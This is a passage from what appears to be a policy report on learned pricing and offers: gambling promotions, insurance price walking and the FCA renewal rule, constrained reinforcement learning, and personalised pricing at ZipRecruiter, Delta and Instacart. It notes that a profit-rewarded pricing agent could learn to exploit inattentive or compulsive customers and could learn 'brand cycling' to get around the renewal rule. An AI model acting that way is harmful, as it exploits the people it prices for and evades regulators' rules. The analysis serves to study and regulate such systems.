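There is decent experimental evidence that offers cause harm, though not specifically offers chosen by a learning algorithm. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, randomly assigned regular Australian bettors either to opt out of emails, texts and other direct marketing from their betting companies or to continue as usual. Over two weeks, the opt-out group placed 23 percent fewer bets and staked 39 percent less (about 113 Australian dollars each, compared with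 186). They also reported 67 percent fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their betting.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants reported their own outcomes and knew whether they had opted out, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The researchers also excluded 151 people who were supposed to opt out but sent no proof, which left 96 in that group and 131 in the other. People organised enough to send proof may be better at controlling their betting, so the true effect could be smaller, although the two groups had similar problem-gambling scores at the start.

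Evidence on how companies choose whom to send offers to comes mostly from journalists. *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model* (Tupikova, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the US betting company DraftKings. According to the Times, DraftKings had a model in 2023 that estimated each online casino player's losses for every promotion received, and the company sent more bonuses to the players with the highest estimates. This is the free-bet calculation above, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) notes that the investigation includes on-the-record testimony from former employees.

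In a reply to three members of Congress, DraftKings denied targeting likely losers but withheld its loss and revenue figures (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that Massachusetts is investigating the company and that regulators in Maine are monitoring the matter.

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how Pearson, a ProPublica reporter, imitated a problem gambler's betting on the app and lost $10,000. A week in, the day after he lost $1,800 on basketball, DraftKings emailed him to welcome him to a VIP programme. We can't tell from one account what triggered the invitation, and a big winner might have received one too.

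Published accounts of learned offers in these markets describe gains in sales. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Dream11, an Indian platform where people at the time paid to enter fantasy-sports contests for cash prizes. The system used a *bandit*, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that ignores how today's choice affects tomorrow's state. The bandit changed how many entries each contest allowed, using data such as a user's recent transactions, past winnings and predicted risk of leaving. Its reward gave a weight of 1.0 to revenue, meaning the total entry fees a user paid, and 0.5 each to short-term activity and a predictor of long-term retention.

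Revenue rose by 0.42 percent in a test on 6 million users and by 0.51 percent after the full launch. The small change in the number of daily users wasn't statistically significant. The extra revenue therefore probably came from people paying slightly more each, but the averages don't show whether a few heavy players paid most of it.

In *Personalized Bundle Recommendation in Online Games*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) used a neural network, again without reinforcement learning, to choose which bundles of virtual items to offer players of a NetEase game. The share of offers that led to a purchase rose by more than 60 percent, and the value of sales rose by more than 15 percent.

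These findings make it likely that a learned policy with revenue or return visits in its reward would send extra offers to compulsive users. This is still an inference, because the Australian trial tested ordinary marketing, and the Dream11 and NetEase figures measure money and activity, not harm.

### Satisfaction or compulsion

One objection is that people mostly return to places they like. A restaurant with many regulars is probably good, and an agent that learned to attract regulars would be helping its customers. Gamblers in research for Britain's Gambling Commission likewise valued promotions highly and compared using them to "finding the best deal" elsewhere. Nearly half the bettors in the Australian trial had little or no gambling problem when it began.

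This reply is right about most shopping, and probably about most Taobao coupons. It is weaker for gambling, where customers' opinions of an offer can change. The interviews in *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* found that messages people had once considered good customer service came to seem manipulative after they distanced themselves from gambling. One man reasoned that an offer of 3,000 kroner would lead him to gamble 40,000. The Gambling Commission also found that promotions made it harder for people to keep track of their losses. A satisfaction survey sent with a free bet would not detect these problems.

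A better test would be to pause the offers for a random group of customers, wait a few weeks, and ask whether they want the offers back. Satisfied customers should miss them, while people who felt unable to resist them should be relieved. For Taobao Deals, it would also help to know how many of the extra visits led to purchases that buyers kept.

Betting records can also help identify people at risk. The New Statesman describes how a researcher named Clark used half a billion bets by about 30,000 people to predict who had a history of *self-exclusion*, meaning that they had asked a gambling company to bar them. The strongest predictor was how much the amount bet varied from one session to the next, which may be a sign of people chasing their losses. *Combatting problem gambling with data analytics* (2015), on the Open Policy blog, describes an earlier project that used 19 possible markers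 of harm and detected at-risk players 66 percent better than the industry standard of the time. An operator could use such predictions to stop sending offers to people at risk, but the same predictions would help an agent rewarded for revenue find the people who lose the most.

Legal consent is a poor way to tell compulsive customers from others, because a compulsive gambler's consent can be as valid as anyone else's. A recovering gambling addict sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its profiling and marketing, and in April 2026 the Court of Appeal in London sent the case back to the High Court (SBC News, *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court*, 2026). The judges held that a company's knowledge that a customer is a problem gambler has no bearing on whether the customer consented, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising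 case*.

Outsiders can't run most of these checks, because the operators hold the account records. In *Evidence theme 4*, the Gambling Commission says it doesn't know how operators use algorithms and AI, and expects that finding out will probably require those records.

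## Insurance renewals with a floor on customer retention

A seller can also require the agent to retain enough customers while it pursues another goal. This is useful to insurers, which send each customer a renewal quote every year. A higher quote earns more from those who stay but makes more customers leave. *Pricing Strategy Optimization Considering Customer Sensitivity* (2016), a post from the Spanish bank BBVA's AI Factory, names retention and revenue as the two objectives of a pricing strategy. It describes a way to compute the *Pareto frontier*, the set of strategies in which neither can rise unless the other falls.

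In *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry*, Krasheninnikova, García and colleagues (2019) treated renewal pricing as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent adjusts renewal prices, and tested this approach on real data from BBVA's insurance division. They compared two objectives. Under the first, the agent maximises revenue, and the researchers examine the effect on retention. Under the second, it maximises revenue without letting retention fall below a threshold. The learning is *model-free*, meaning the agent learns from the results of its prices without first building a model of how customers respond.

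The threshold applies to the number of customers who stay, regardless of who they are. Young, Rogers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* that the BBVA study constrains only the size of the customer base, whereas their own agent also tracks its composition. A separate BBVA study put fairness into the reward itself. A floor on the total still makes each customer's quote depend on how many others have stayed. If many customers have left by June, the agent has to quote lower prices for the rest of the year.

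### How a multiplier enforces the floor

The states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning make up a *Markov decision process*, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second quantity that the agent must keep above or below a limit. Let J(π) be the expected profit under policy π, R(π) the expected number of renewals, and d the floor. The problem is to

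maximise J(π) subject to R(π) ≥ d

The usual method folds the limit into the objective, using a multiplier λ that can't be negative. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ [R(π) − d]

For a given λ, the agent looks for the policy with the highest L, as if it received a bonus of λ for every renewal. After each round, the multiplier changes by a step proportional to the shortfall:

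λ ← max(0, λ + η [d − R(π)])

Here η sets how much λ changes at each step. While renewals are below the floor, λ rises and the reward gives more weight to keeping customers. When renewals are above the floor, λ falls, and it stops at zero if the agent would meet the floor anyway.

Suppose an insurer has 200 customers who each pay 500 and cost 400 to insure. Half are shoppers, who compare quotes every year, and half are inert and mostly let the policy renew. At a price of 500, 90 shoppers and 95 inert customers renew. At 600, 40 shoppers and 93 inert customers renew. The insurer wants 90 percent retention, or 180 renewals, and for now it charges everyone the same price.

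With λ at 0, the agent charges 600, which earns 26,600, rather than 500, which earns 18,500. Only 133 customers renew at 600, 47 short of the floor. If η is 1, λ rises by 47 each round the agent charges 600, reaching 188 after four rounds. A price of 500 earns 8,100 less but keeps 52 more customers, so it becomes the better choice once λ passes about 156. The agent therefore returns to 500 when λ reaches 188. Then 185 customers renew, five more than the floor requires, and λ falls by 5 a round until the agent charges 600 again.

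With only two prices, the agent never settles on one. It charges 600 in about one round in ten, so renewals average 180. With smaller steps and more prices, it could settle on a price in between. An insurer that wants the floor to hold every year, not just on average, has to write that into the constraint.

In principle, solving for the right multiplier gives the same value as solving the constrained problem directly. *ClauseLens* (2025), which applies constrained reinforcement learning to reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy), cites work by Paternain and colleagues showing that such problems have this property, called a "zero duality gap".

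Young and colleagues instead fix λ in advance. Their agent quotes prices to new customers, and its objective is total profit minus λ times a score from 0 to 1. The score measures how far the mix of customers the agent wins differs from the mix the insurer wanted, so λ is the profit the insurer would give up to swap the worst possible mix for the best. In a simulated market, the agent earned more than a baseline that mimics current industry practice, and its customer mix was no worse. A fixed λ is simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet any particular limit.

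### Raising the price only for people who don't look

Now let the agent charge the two groups different prices.

| Shoppers pay | Inert customers pay | Renewals | Retention | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 185 | 92.5% | 92,500 | 18,500 |
| 600 | 600 | 133 | 66.5% | 79,800 | 26,600 |
| 500 | 600 | 183 | 91.5% | 100,800 | 27,600 |

The floor blocks the uniform rise but not the targeted one, which is the most profitable of the three. The multiplier stays at zero, so the agent prices as it would with no floor. It exploits customers' inattention, since the 93 inert customers who renew pay a total of 9,300 more for the same policy. The insurer's profit rises by 9,100 because it loses the margin on two customers who left.

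An agent rewarded with revenue, as in the BBVA study, would also choose the targeted rise. It would reject the uniform rise even without a floor, since revenue would fall to 79,800.

A tighter floor doesn't help the inert customers much either. At 92 percent the insurer needs 184 renewals, and the targeted rise leaves it one short. Cutting the inert group's price back to 500 would cost 9,100 and keep two more people, which is worth it only if λ exceeds 4,550, more than 45 times the original margin on a customer. If charging shoppers 490 keeps one more of them, that costs only 810, so the agent will do it first. Shoppers then get a discount, much like the coupons for likely leavers, and the inert customers still pay 600.

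Retention therefore doesn't measure how much customers benefit. The floor protected everyone when the insurer had to charge a single price, because losing shoppers limited what it could charge inert customers, but that protection ended when the insurer could charge the two groups different prices.

Data from a large Dutch car insurer suggest that an insurer can raise its profit while limiting how many customers leave. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (Verschuren, 2022) used renewals from 2017 to 2019 and the prices offered by six large competitors to estimate how customers would have responded to quotes they never received. The study used statistical methods, with no learning agent. It found that the insurer could have made substantially more profit even with fewer customers leaving. Verschuren also planned quotes over three consecutive renewals while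 capping the overall share of customers who left each year, and most policies looked underpriced from the insurer's side. Some of the gain could come from lower quotes to customers who were about to leave, so it need not all be at the expense of inert customers.

### Price walking in Britain

British insurers had already found this pricing strategy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, spent two years studying home and motor insurance. *General insurance pricing practices* (FCA, 2020) reports that most firms in its sample practised *price walking*, raising the price each year for customers who renewed. The firms used models to predict how each customer's chance of renewing changed with the price, and adjusted the margin for each customer. The report doesn't attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the calculation is the same as the one in the table above.

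The FCA compared what new and long-standing customers paid for a typical risk, so the price gaps below don't reflect differences in the cost of insuring them.

| Policy | New customer | Customer of more than 5 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

About 10 million policies belonged to people who had stayed with their insurer for five years or more. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. These policyholders tended to be older and to know less about how renewal pricing worked. There was some evidence that vulnerable people paid more for home insurance, but none for motor insurance.

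The FCA found no evidence that the insurers' overall profits were excessive. Firms often sold the first year's cover at a loss and recovered the money from later renewals, and home insurers spent 29 percent of premiums on acquiring customers. Much of the excess paid by customers who renewed without shopping around therefore went on discounts for new customers and the marketing used to attract them.

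Here, a far-sighted agent can treat customers worse than a short-sighted one. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would never sell a policy for 380 if it costs the insurer 400. With a discount factor of 0.9, it might accept the loss of 20 this year for a 93 percent chance of earning 200 next year, which is worth about 167 today.

The FCA accepts that price discrimination strengthens competition when a firm offers lower prices to people who are willing to switch brands. But charging more to people who don't know they have a bad deal weakens competition, because they don't shop around and rivals can't win them over.

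### A ceiling on the renewal quote

Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a customer more to renew home or motor cover than they would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel. They must also make cancelling automatic renewal at least as easy as buying the policy. Some had previously required customers to phone to cancel it.

Suppose the insurer in the example has no other lawful reason to quote the two groups differently. The rule then removes the third row of the table. An agent that maximized only profit from existing customers would charge everyone 600, and the shoppers would be worse off. Adding the 90 percent floor would force it to stay near 500, so a floor that was useless on its own becomes useful once the insurer can't charge the two groups different prices. The FCA relied on competition to keep the price down, since an insurer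 that raises its price for new customers loses them to rivals.

Many respondents doubted that the FCA's proposals would be enough. They warned that insurers would recover the money by charging new customers more. Some added that people would stop shopping around, which would weaken competition and raise average prices in the long run.

FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) later checked the effects in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using data on about a tenth of the policies that 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers sold between 2019 and early 2024. Average prices, unadjusted for inflation or risk, changed as follows.

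| Market | Customers | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | New | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home | Existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor | New | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor | Existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

The gap in home insurance almost halved, from £95 to £49, but nearly all of the change came from new customers paying more. On these figures alone, the objectors were right. However, the expected cost of claims on a home policy rose by about £45 over the same period, roughly as much as new customers' prices did. Existing customers' prices didn't rise with it, so they probably did gain. (Several firms changed how they calculate expected claims, which makes this comparison a rough one.)

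In motor insurance, new customers are riskier on average than existing ones. They used to pay only £21 more and now pay £109 more, which Chan and colleagues count as a success because the gap reflects the risk better. In both markets, insurers' margins still rise the longer a customer stays, but much less steeply than before.

To separate the rule's effect from inflation, they compared groups of policies on which insurers had raised prices steeply from one renewal to the next with groups on which insurers had hardly done so. In motor insurance, the rule lowered the average price by an estimated £6.63, or a little over 1 percent, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save drivers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. In home insurance, they found no statistically significant effect. Because the method compares groups, it would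 miss any change that affected all of them equally, such as weaker competition across the market.

There is little sign that the rule raised average prices, but it did redistribute money between customers, and nobody knows exactly who gained. The winners may be vulnerable people who couldn't shop around, or wealthy people who didn't bother. The new customers who lost their discounts may be experienced bargain hunters or people who badly needed the lower price. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had data on policies rather than on the people who held them.

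Their figures also illustrate how little an insurer can learn from its overall retention rate, which hardly changed with the reform. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor. Newer customers left a little more often and long-standing ones a little less.

### What a profit-seeking agent could still do

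The rule forbids insurers to charge customers more for staying, but insurers may still earn a higher margin on groups that are less inclined to switch, as long as new customers in those groups pay the same price. People who chose their policy for reasons other than price are also more likely to renew, which is one reason margins can still rise with tenure at an insurer that obeys the rule. But the insurer now has to offer the high price to new customers too, many of whom are looking at a comparison site.

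Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the rule. In *brand cycling*, an insurer launches a brand at a low price, builds up a customer base, and then raises the price for new and existing customers alike. The brand stops growing, customers who don't switch pay the higher price, and the insurer attracts new customers with another brand. In *tiered pricing*, the insurer sells new customers a cheaper "bronze" version and relabels the existing policy "silver" or "gold". The number of basic car policies on the comparison site Go.Compare almost tripled after the rule took effect, although households were also short of money and may have wanted cheaper cover. FCA supervisors attributed most of the breaches they found to technical errors and saw no evidence of deliberate avoidance.

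An agent that prices several brands and is rewarded for the insurer's total profit over several years could learn brand cycling by trial and error, without anyone suggesting it. Each quote would still comply with the rule, which is a reason to check prices across all of a firm's brands as well as quote by quote.

Recent research on learned insurance pricing mostly concerns how to learn from scarce data, and the rewards are conventional. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose that an insurer first charge randomised prices and record the results. It can then estimate what any other pricing rule would have earned. If one customer in ten received a certain price at random, each of them counts as ten when the insurer evaluates a rule that charges everyone that price. Randomising also prevents an agent from drawing false lessons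 from past prices, which are normally higher for riskier customers. The reward is revenue or profit, and the tests use synthetic travel-insurance customers. Yi, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Dynamic Pricing Strategy for Life Insurance*, uses a deep Q-network to balance risk control, customer retention and the insurer's returns, so the customer's interest again appears only as retention.

In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning*, Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train an agent to quote prices to new customers. Two of the researchers worked for the British insurer esure. Customers accept fewer than 2 percent of quotes, so most quotes teach the agent very little. The researchers therefore use past data to estimate how likely each customer is to accept a given price, and reward the agent with the expected profit instead of waiting for a rare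 sale. On synthetic data, it beat every alternative except an agent that could see the whole market.

The reward counts only the first year's profit, not renewals. Treetanthiploet and colleagues chose this because profits several years away are hard to predict, but it also means that the agent has no reason to sell at a loss now and overcharge later. However, the reward omits a cost created by the British rule, which caps renewal quotes at the price for new customers. A £10 cut to win a driver on a comparison site can also take £10 off the renewal of every equivalent driver who bought through that site. If an insurer included this cost in the reward, the agent would offer new customers smaller discounts.

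## Prices set from personal data

The insurer in the previous section needed to know only whether its customers compared quotes. Online sellers can know much more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found in a preliminary report in January 2025 that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help them individualise online prices (Durbin 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The data included shoppers' locations, their browsing histories and how long they left items in their virtual carts. *Personalised pricing* means charging people different prices for the same thing on the basis of such data.

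### Three buyers and what the agent knows

An agent that observes nothing about its customers has to learn one price for all of them. If the seller adds personal data to the state, the agent learns a separate value for each combination of price and kind of customer. Suppose 40 percent of the customers who arrive from a comparison site buy at 60, and 70 percent of those who type in the shop's address do. Those are about the shares of each group willing to pay at least 60. The most profitable price for each group depends on what its customers are willing to pay, so an agent that has learned those prices has in effect estimated this, even though it doesn't record it. A reward for profit and access to personal data are enough for this to happen without any instruction from the seller.

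Suppose three buyers value a product at 30, 60 and 90. Each buys only if the price is at least 1 below their own valuation, and the product costs nothing to supply.

| What the agent can tell | Prices | Buyers served | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 for everyone | 2 | 118 | 32 |
| Who values it at 30 | 29, 59, 59 | 3 | 147 | 33 |
| What each buyer will pay | 29, 59, 89 | 3 | 177 | 3 |

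With a single price, the buyer who values the product at 30 doesn't buy it. An agent that recognises this buyer offers a price of 29, and nobody else pays more, as with the student rate in the first section. An agent that can also tell the other two buyers apart still sells to all three, but the seller now takes 177 of the 180 that the product is worth to them in total. The extra data brings in no new customers and only moves 30 from one buyer to the seller.

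As with the loyal coupon user, whether that buyer is exploited depends on why they would pay more. They may like the product a lot, or they may not know that a rival sells it for 40.

Real agents don't reach the last row, because people with identical data still want different things. Researchers have to measure how close the agents get and who gains as they get closer.

### ZipRecruiter's random prices

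Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied personalized pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website that matches job seekers with employers. Job seekers use it for free and employers pay a monthly subscription, which in 2015 was $99 for small firms with a few jobs to fill. The study used statistical estimation, not reinforcement learning. They ran one price experiment, fitted a model of demand, calculated the most profitable prices and tried them in a second experiment. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same data and a reward for profit would look for the same prices.

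In ZipRecruiter's first experiment, which ran for about a month from late August 2015, 7,867 firms reached the payment page. ZipRecruiter showed each firm one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. 24 percent of firms subscribed at $99 and 18 percent at $199, so doubling the price lost only a quarter of the customers. Since another subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, it had been charging far less than the profit-maximising price.

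For the personalised prices, Dubé and Misra estimated each firm's chance of subscribing at price p:

Pr(subscribe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp))

Here a measures how much the firm wants the service, and b, a negative number, measures how strongly the price deters it. Both depend on details the firm entered when registering, such as its state, the kind of job and the benefits it offers. The researchers turned twelve such details into 133 yes-or-no variables, each of which could shift a, b or both. Ordinary methods can't reliably estimate the resulting 266 possible effects from fewer than 8,000 firms, so the researchers used LASSO, a method that drops effects with little support in the data by penalising all of them. They repeated the estimation 100 times on randomly reweighted data and gave each firm the price with the highest average profit across the 100 versions.

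In this model, if two firms are equally keen to buy but one is half as sensitive to price, the best price to charge it is twice as high. A few answers on a form can therefore change a price substantially. The calculated prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, but ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. Dubé and Misra therefore predicted the results with and without that cap.

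| Pricing | Monthly price | Share subscribing | Revenue per firm | Consumer surplus per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71 |
| Personalised, capped | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93 |

The old price of $99 brought in $25.09 per firm. Personalised prices without a cap would raise that by 86 percent, but about two thirds of the increase would come from charging everyone more, which requires no personal data.

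The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the predictions on 5,315 new firms. About a quarter saw $99, a quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personalised price of at most $499. Revenue per firm was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively, close to the predicted $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05. Personalised prices earned about 10 percent more than the single price of $249. That difference is a little uncertain (p = 0.069), but the accuracy of the predictions makes it more believable.

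### Who paid less

Uncapped personalised prices cut total consumer surplus by 25 percent compared with the best single price of $327, and customers lost more in dollars than the seller gained. Yet 63 percent of firms would have seen a lower price, and most firms gained a little, while a minority with a high willingness to pay lost a lot. The winners tended to be small companies hiring part-time staff, and the losers larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits. Personalised pricing can be better for customers overall if firms that get little surplus are given more weight. The harmonic mean of surplus, which weights those firms heavily, rises by 39 percent.

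The 63 percent figure, sometimes cited without its baseline, is the share of firms quoted less than $327, a price ZipRecruiter never charged. Most of those firms didn't subscribe, so they gained only the option to do so at the lower price. None of the personalised prices was below the $99 that firms had been paying. ZipRecruiter later charged everyone $249, and because the median personalised price was $277, most firms would have done better under the uniform price. Compared with that price, even capped personalised prices cut total surplus by 11 percent.

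Dubé and Misra defend the $327 benchmark by arguing that a mature company would eventually have found its best single price. The benchmark is a fair way to isolate the effect of personal data, but it is a poor guide to how customers would feel about the change.

A longer horizon would have lowered prices somewhat. If we assume, for simplicity, that a subscriber renews each month with the same probability that a new firm signs up, the best single price falls from $327 to $261. This is again an effect of the discount factor, because a firm driven away by a high price doesn't pay next month's fee either.

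The 25 percent loss is less certain than the revenue figures. About a quarter of the uncapped prices exceeded $399, the highest price tested, so the loss depends partly on guesses about how firms would react above that level. The model also leaves out rival sellers, and the buyers were businesses. Shoppers who learned that their postcode raised their price would have reason to lie about it, but these firms had a reason to answer the registration questions honestly because the site used their answers to find them candidates.

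### Delta and Fetcherr

ZipRecruiter let the researchers publish its name and its prices. Outsiders usually know much less, as the dispute over Delta Air Lines illustrates.

Delta uses software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company founded in 2019, to help set fares. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told investors in summer 2025 that the software helped price about 3 percent of flights and that Delta planned to expand it (Novak, 2026, *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*). Delta's president at the time, Glen Hauenstein, had described the technology to investors as giving a price "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". This remark is now part of a lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026).

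Eight plaintiffs filed the suit in a federal court in Georgia on 1 December 2026 and are seeking class-action status. They allege that Delta builds profiles of people from their activity on its website and app, public records, and information from financial firms and credit agencies. Delta allegedly passes these profiles to Fetcherr and to Sabre, another technology company. The two companies' AI systems then allegedly determine the fares and offers each person sees. The plaintiffs say this breaks Delta's contractual promises to offer the lowest applicable published fare to passengers who book directly and to handle their information as its privacy policy describes.

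Delta told Novak that it has never used, is not testing and does not plan to use any fare product that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data. It had given three US senators a similar answer in 2025. Delta said that fares depend on demand for the route, competition and how early someone books, and that Fetcherr's software analyses market data to help human analysts. Sabre declined to comment on the suit.

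The public facts fit either account. Hauenstein's remark sounds like personalised pricing, but an airline that reprices every few minutes also produces a fare for one person at one moment, without knowing who that person is. A list of the pricing agent's inputs would settle the matter. Whatever its reward, an agent can't set prices from personal data it never receives, but it will use the data it does receive if doing so raises profit. Comparing the fares that different people see at the same moment would also help. The court may never need to decide whether Delta personalised fares, since Delta could lose over how it shared passengers' data even if it didn't.

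In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, to provide detailed information about personalised pricing. TechSpot reports that the agency wants to know, among other things, whether being in a loyalty programme can change the price someone sees.

### Price tests on Instacart

Instacart, a US grocery-delivery platform, showed different customers different prices. It is still unclear how the software decided which price each customer saw.

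Instacart offered retailers Eversight, a tool for experimenting with prices through AI-generated tests (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of these tests. According to Particle.news' *FTC Probes Instacart's AI Pricing as Company Reaches $60 Million Settlement*, they found that prices for the same item differed between shoppers by up to 23 percent, and basket totals by about 7 percent on average. They estimated that such differences could cost a typical family roughly $1,200 a year. TechSpot reports that the tests on individual shoppers took place in four cities.

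The FTC then demanded information about Eversight, a step that doesn't itself allege wrongdoing. Instacart announced that it would end the tests. In its statement, which FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026) quotes, the company said it had run them with a small number of retailers and that they "missed the mark for some customers". (Instacart also agreed to a $60 million settlement that month, but as the FTC explains, that case was about advertising "free delivery" and then adding service fees.)

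Different prices for different people don't prove that the seller used personal data, because a random test produces the same pattern. ZipRecruiter's first experiment, for example, quoted ten prices to similar firms without looking at who they were. If Instacart's tests were also random, a shopper who overpaid for eggs one week might get cheaper bread the next, and the differences would tend to cancel out. Few families would then lose close to $1,200, a figure that fits a household that gets the more expensive basket every time.

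Sellers can use random price tests to learn which customers to charge more. Dubé and Misra calculated a price for each firm using only the records from the first month of ZipRecruiter's tests and the firms' registration answers. A grocery platform has data on what its customers buy, where they live and how often they order. It is therefore reasonable to object to such tests even if every price was random, and it is hard to see how a shopper could tell random prices from personalized ones.

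### Rules on secrecy, data and prices

A law can bar a pricing agent from taking personal data as input, prohibit certain prices, or merely require the seller to tell customers that their data affects the price. With disclosure alone, the agent changes its behaviour only if the disclosure reduces sales.

Since November 2025, New York State has required most sellers that set a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display a notice beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law does not restrict the pricing itself. Customers cannot learn from the notice which data the seller used or whether their price is higher or lower than other people's.

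Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut went further in 2026. Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026) describes their new laws as restrictions on using shoppers' personal data to determine what they pay. The laws don't limit the price itself, so a shop that uses no personal data can still raise its price for everybody.

Federal policy on personalised pricing is still a proposal, which the FTC's two commissioners approved unanimously in August 2026. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) gives 25 September as the deadline for comments. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) starts from the premise that Congress hasn't given the agency power to ban personalised pricing outright, and relies on an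 existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. Under the proposal, a seller that personalises a price people reasonably expect to be the same for everyone should disclose that it does so, the basis for the price and the types of data involved. Insurance and credit are different because people expect those prices to reflect their own risk.

The FTC's proposal mainly limits secrecy, though it calls for more detail than New York's notice provides. Under the proposal, a business may also break the same law by collecting or using personal data for pricing without adequate disclosure or consent. The statement wouldn't bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case. The agency takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

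That last question matters a great deal, judging by the FTC's own examples. They include:

- a hotel that charges more because data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral
- a ride-hailing company that charges more because the customer has no rival's app installed
- a delivery company that charges more to people who seem unable to leave home
- a shop that charges a recent crime victim more for security cameras

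All four are close to this report's definition of exploitation. Disclosure helps most with the second, since the customer can install another app. The FTC also suggests that informed buyers could use private browsing or a different retailer. A mourner who must be in a particular town on Thursday may have no alternative, and a clear notice would explain the room's high price without lowering it. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues for going beyond disclosure and limiting harmful uses of personal data.

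Companies can get around legal limits on data by using other data to infer what the law removes. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 combinations of the information ZipRecruiter could use, and let it infer the forbidden details from the permitted ones. In all 62, total consumer surplus was lower than under the best single price. But some restrictions left customers worse off than no restriction. Letting ZipRecruiter use everything gave them 1.4 percent more surplus than letting it use only the state, the benefits and the type of company. A complete ban would have raised total consumer surplus, assuming ZipRecruiter then charged $327.

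A price cap left customers better off than any of the partial limits on data. The $499 cap restored about nine tenths of the surplus that customers lost to personalised pricing, and ZipRecruiter still earned 8 percent more than with a single price. Customers kept 98 percent of their single-price surplus under the cap, compared with 87 percent under the least harmful data limit. None of the American rules above limits prices, but the British ban on higher renewal quotes does. A seller could also build a limit on the price gap between groups of customers into the agent's objective.

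### Discounts for poorer buyers

The main argument against banning personalised prices is that a ban would also end personalised discounts. The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that in practice sellers are unsure what each customer will pay and often price below their best guess to avoid losing the sale. On this view, personalised pricing mostly means discounts for customers who have shown they care about price. These customers often have lower incomes, so the discounts help those who need them most.

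An article on The Sling, a website about economics and competition policy, argues that being able to buy something doesn't make a person better off if the price is the most they would pay. For example, someone who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs gains nothing from buying them at $2.65.

That reply is correct about perfect personalised pricing, where a buyer who pays 29 for something worth 30 is hardly better off, but it is less convincing about the imperfect kind that exists. Even if ZipRecruiter had set prices using every answer on its registration form, it would have earned only about 30 percent of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge of each customer, so many of the firms it served would have kept a good part of their surplus. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. A poor patient who can pay only 30 for a medicine may need it as badly as a rich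 one who would pay 90, and would go without it if a ban brought back the single price of 59.

The industry's case is weaker where it assumes that price-sensitive customers are poor. An agent gives discounts to people who would otherwise leave, but poor people sometimes have no alternative. Someone with no car and one shop within walking distance will pay what that shop charges, and an agent with data showing this would raise the price. ZipRecruiter's smaller customers got lower prices than its larger ones, but they were companies, so the study doesn't show how households with different incomes would fare.

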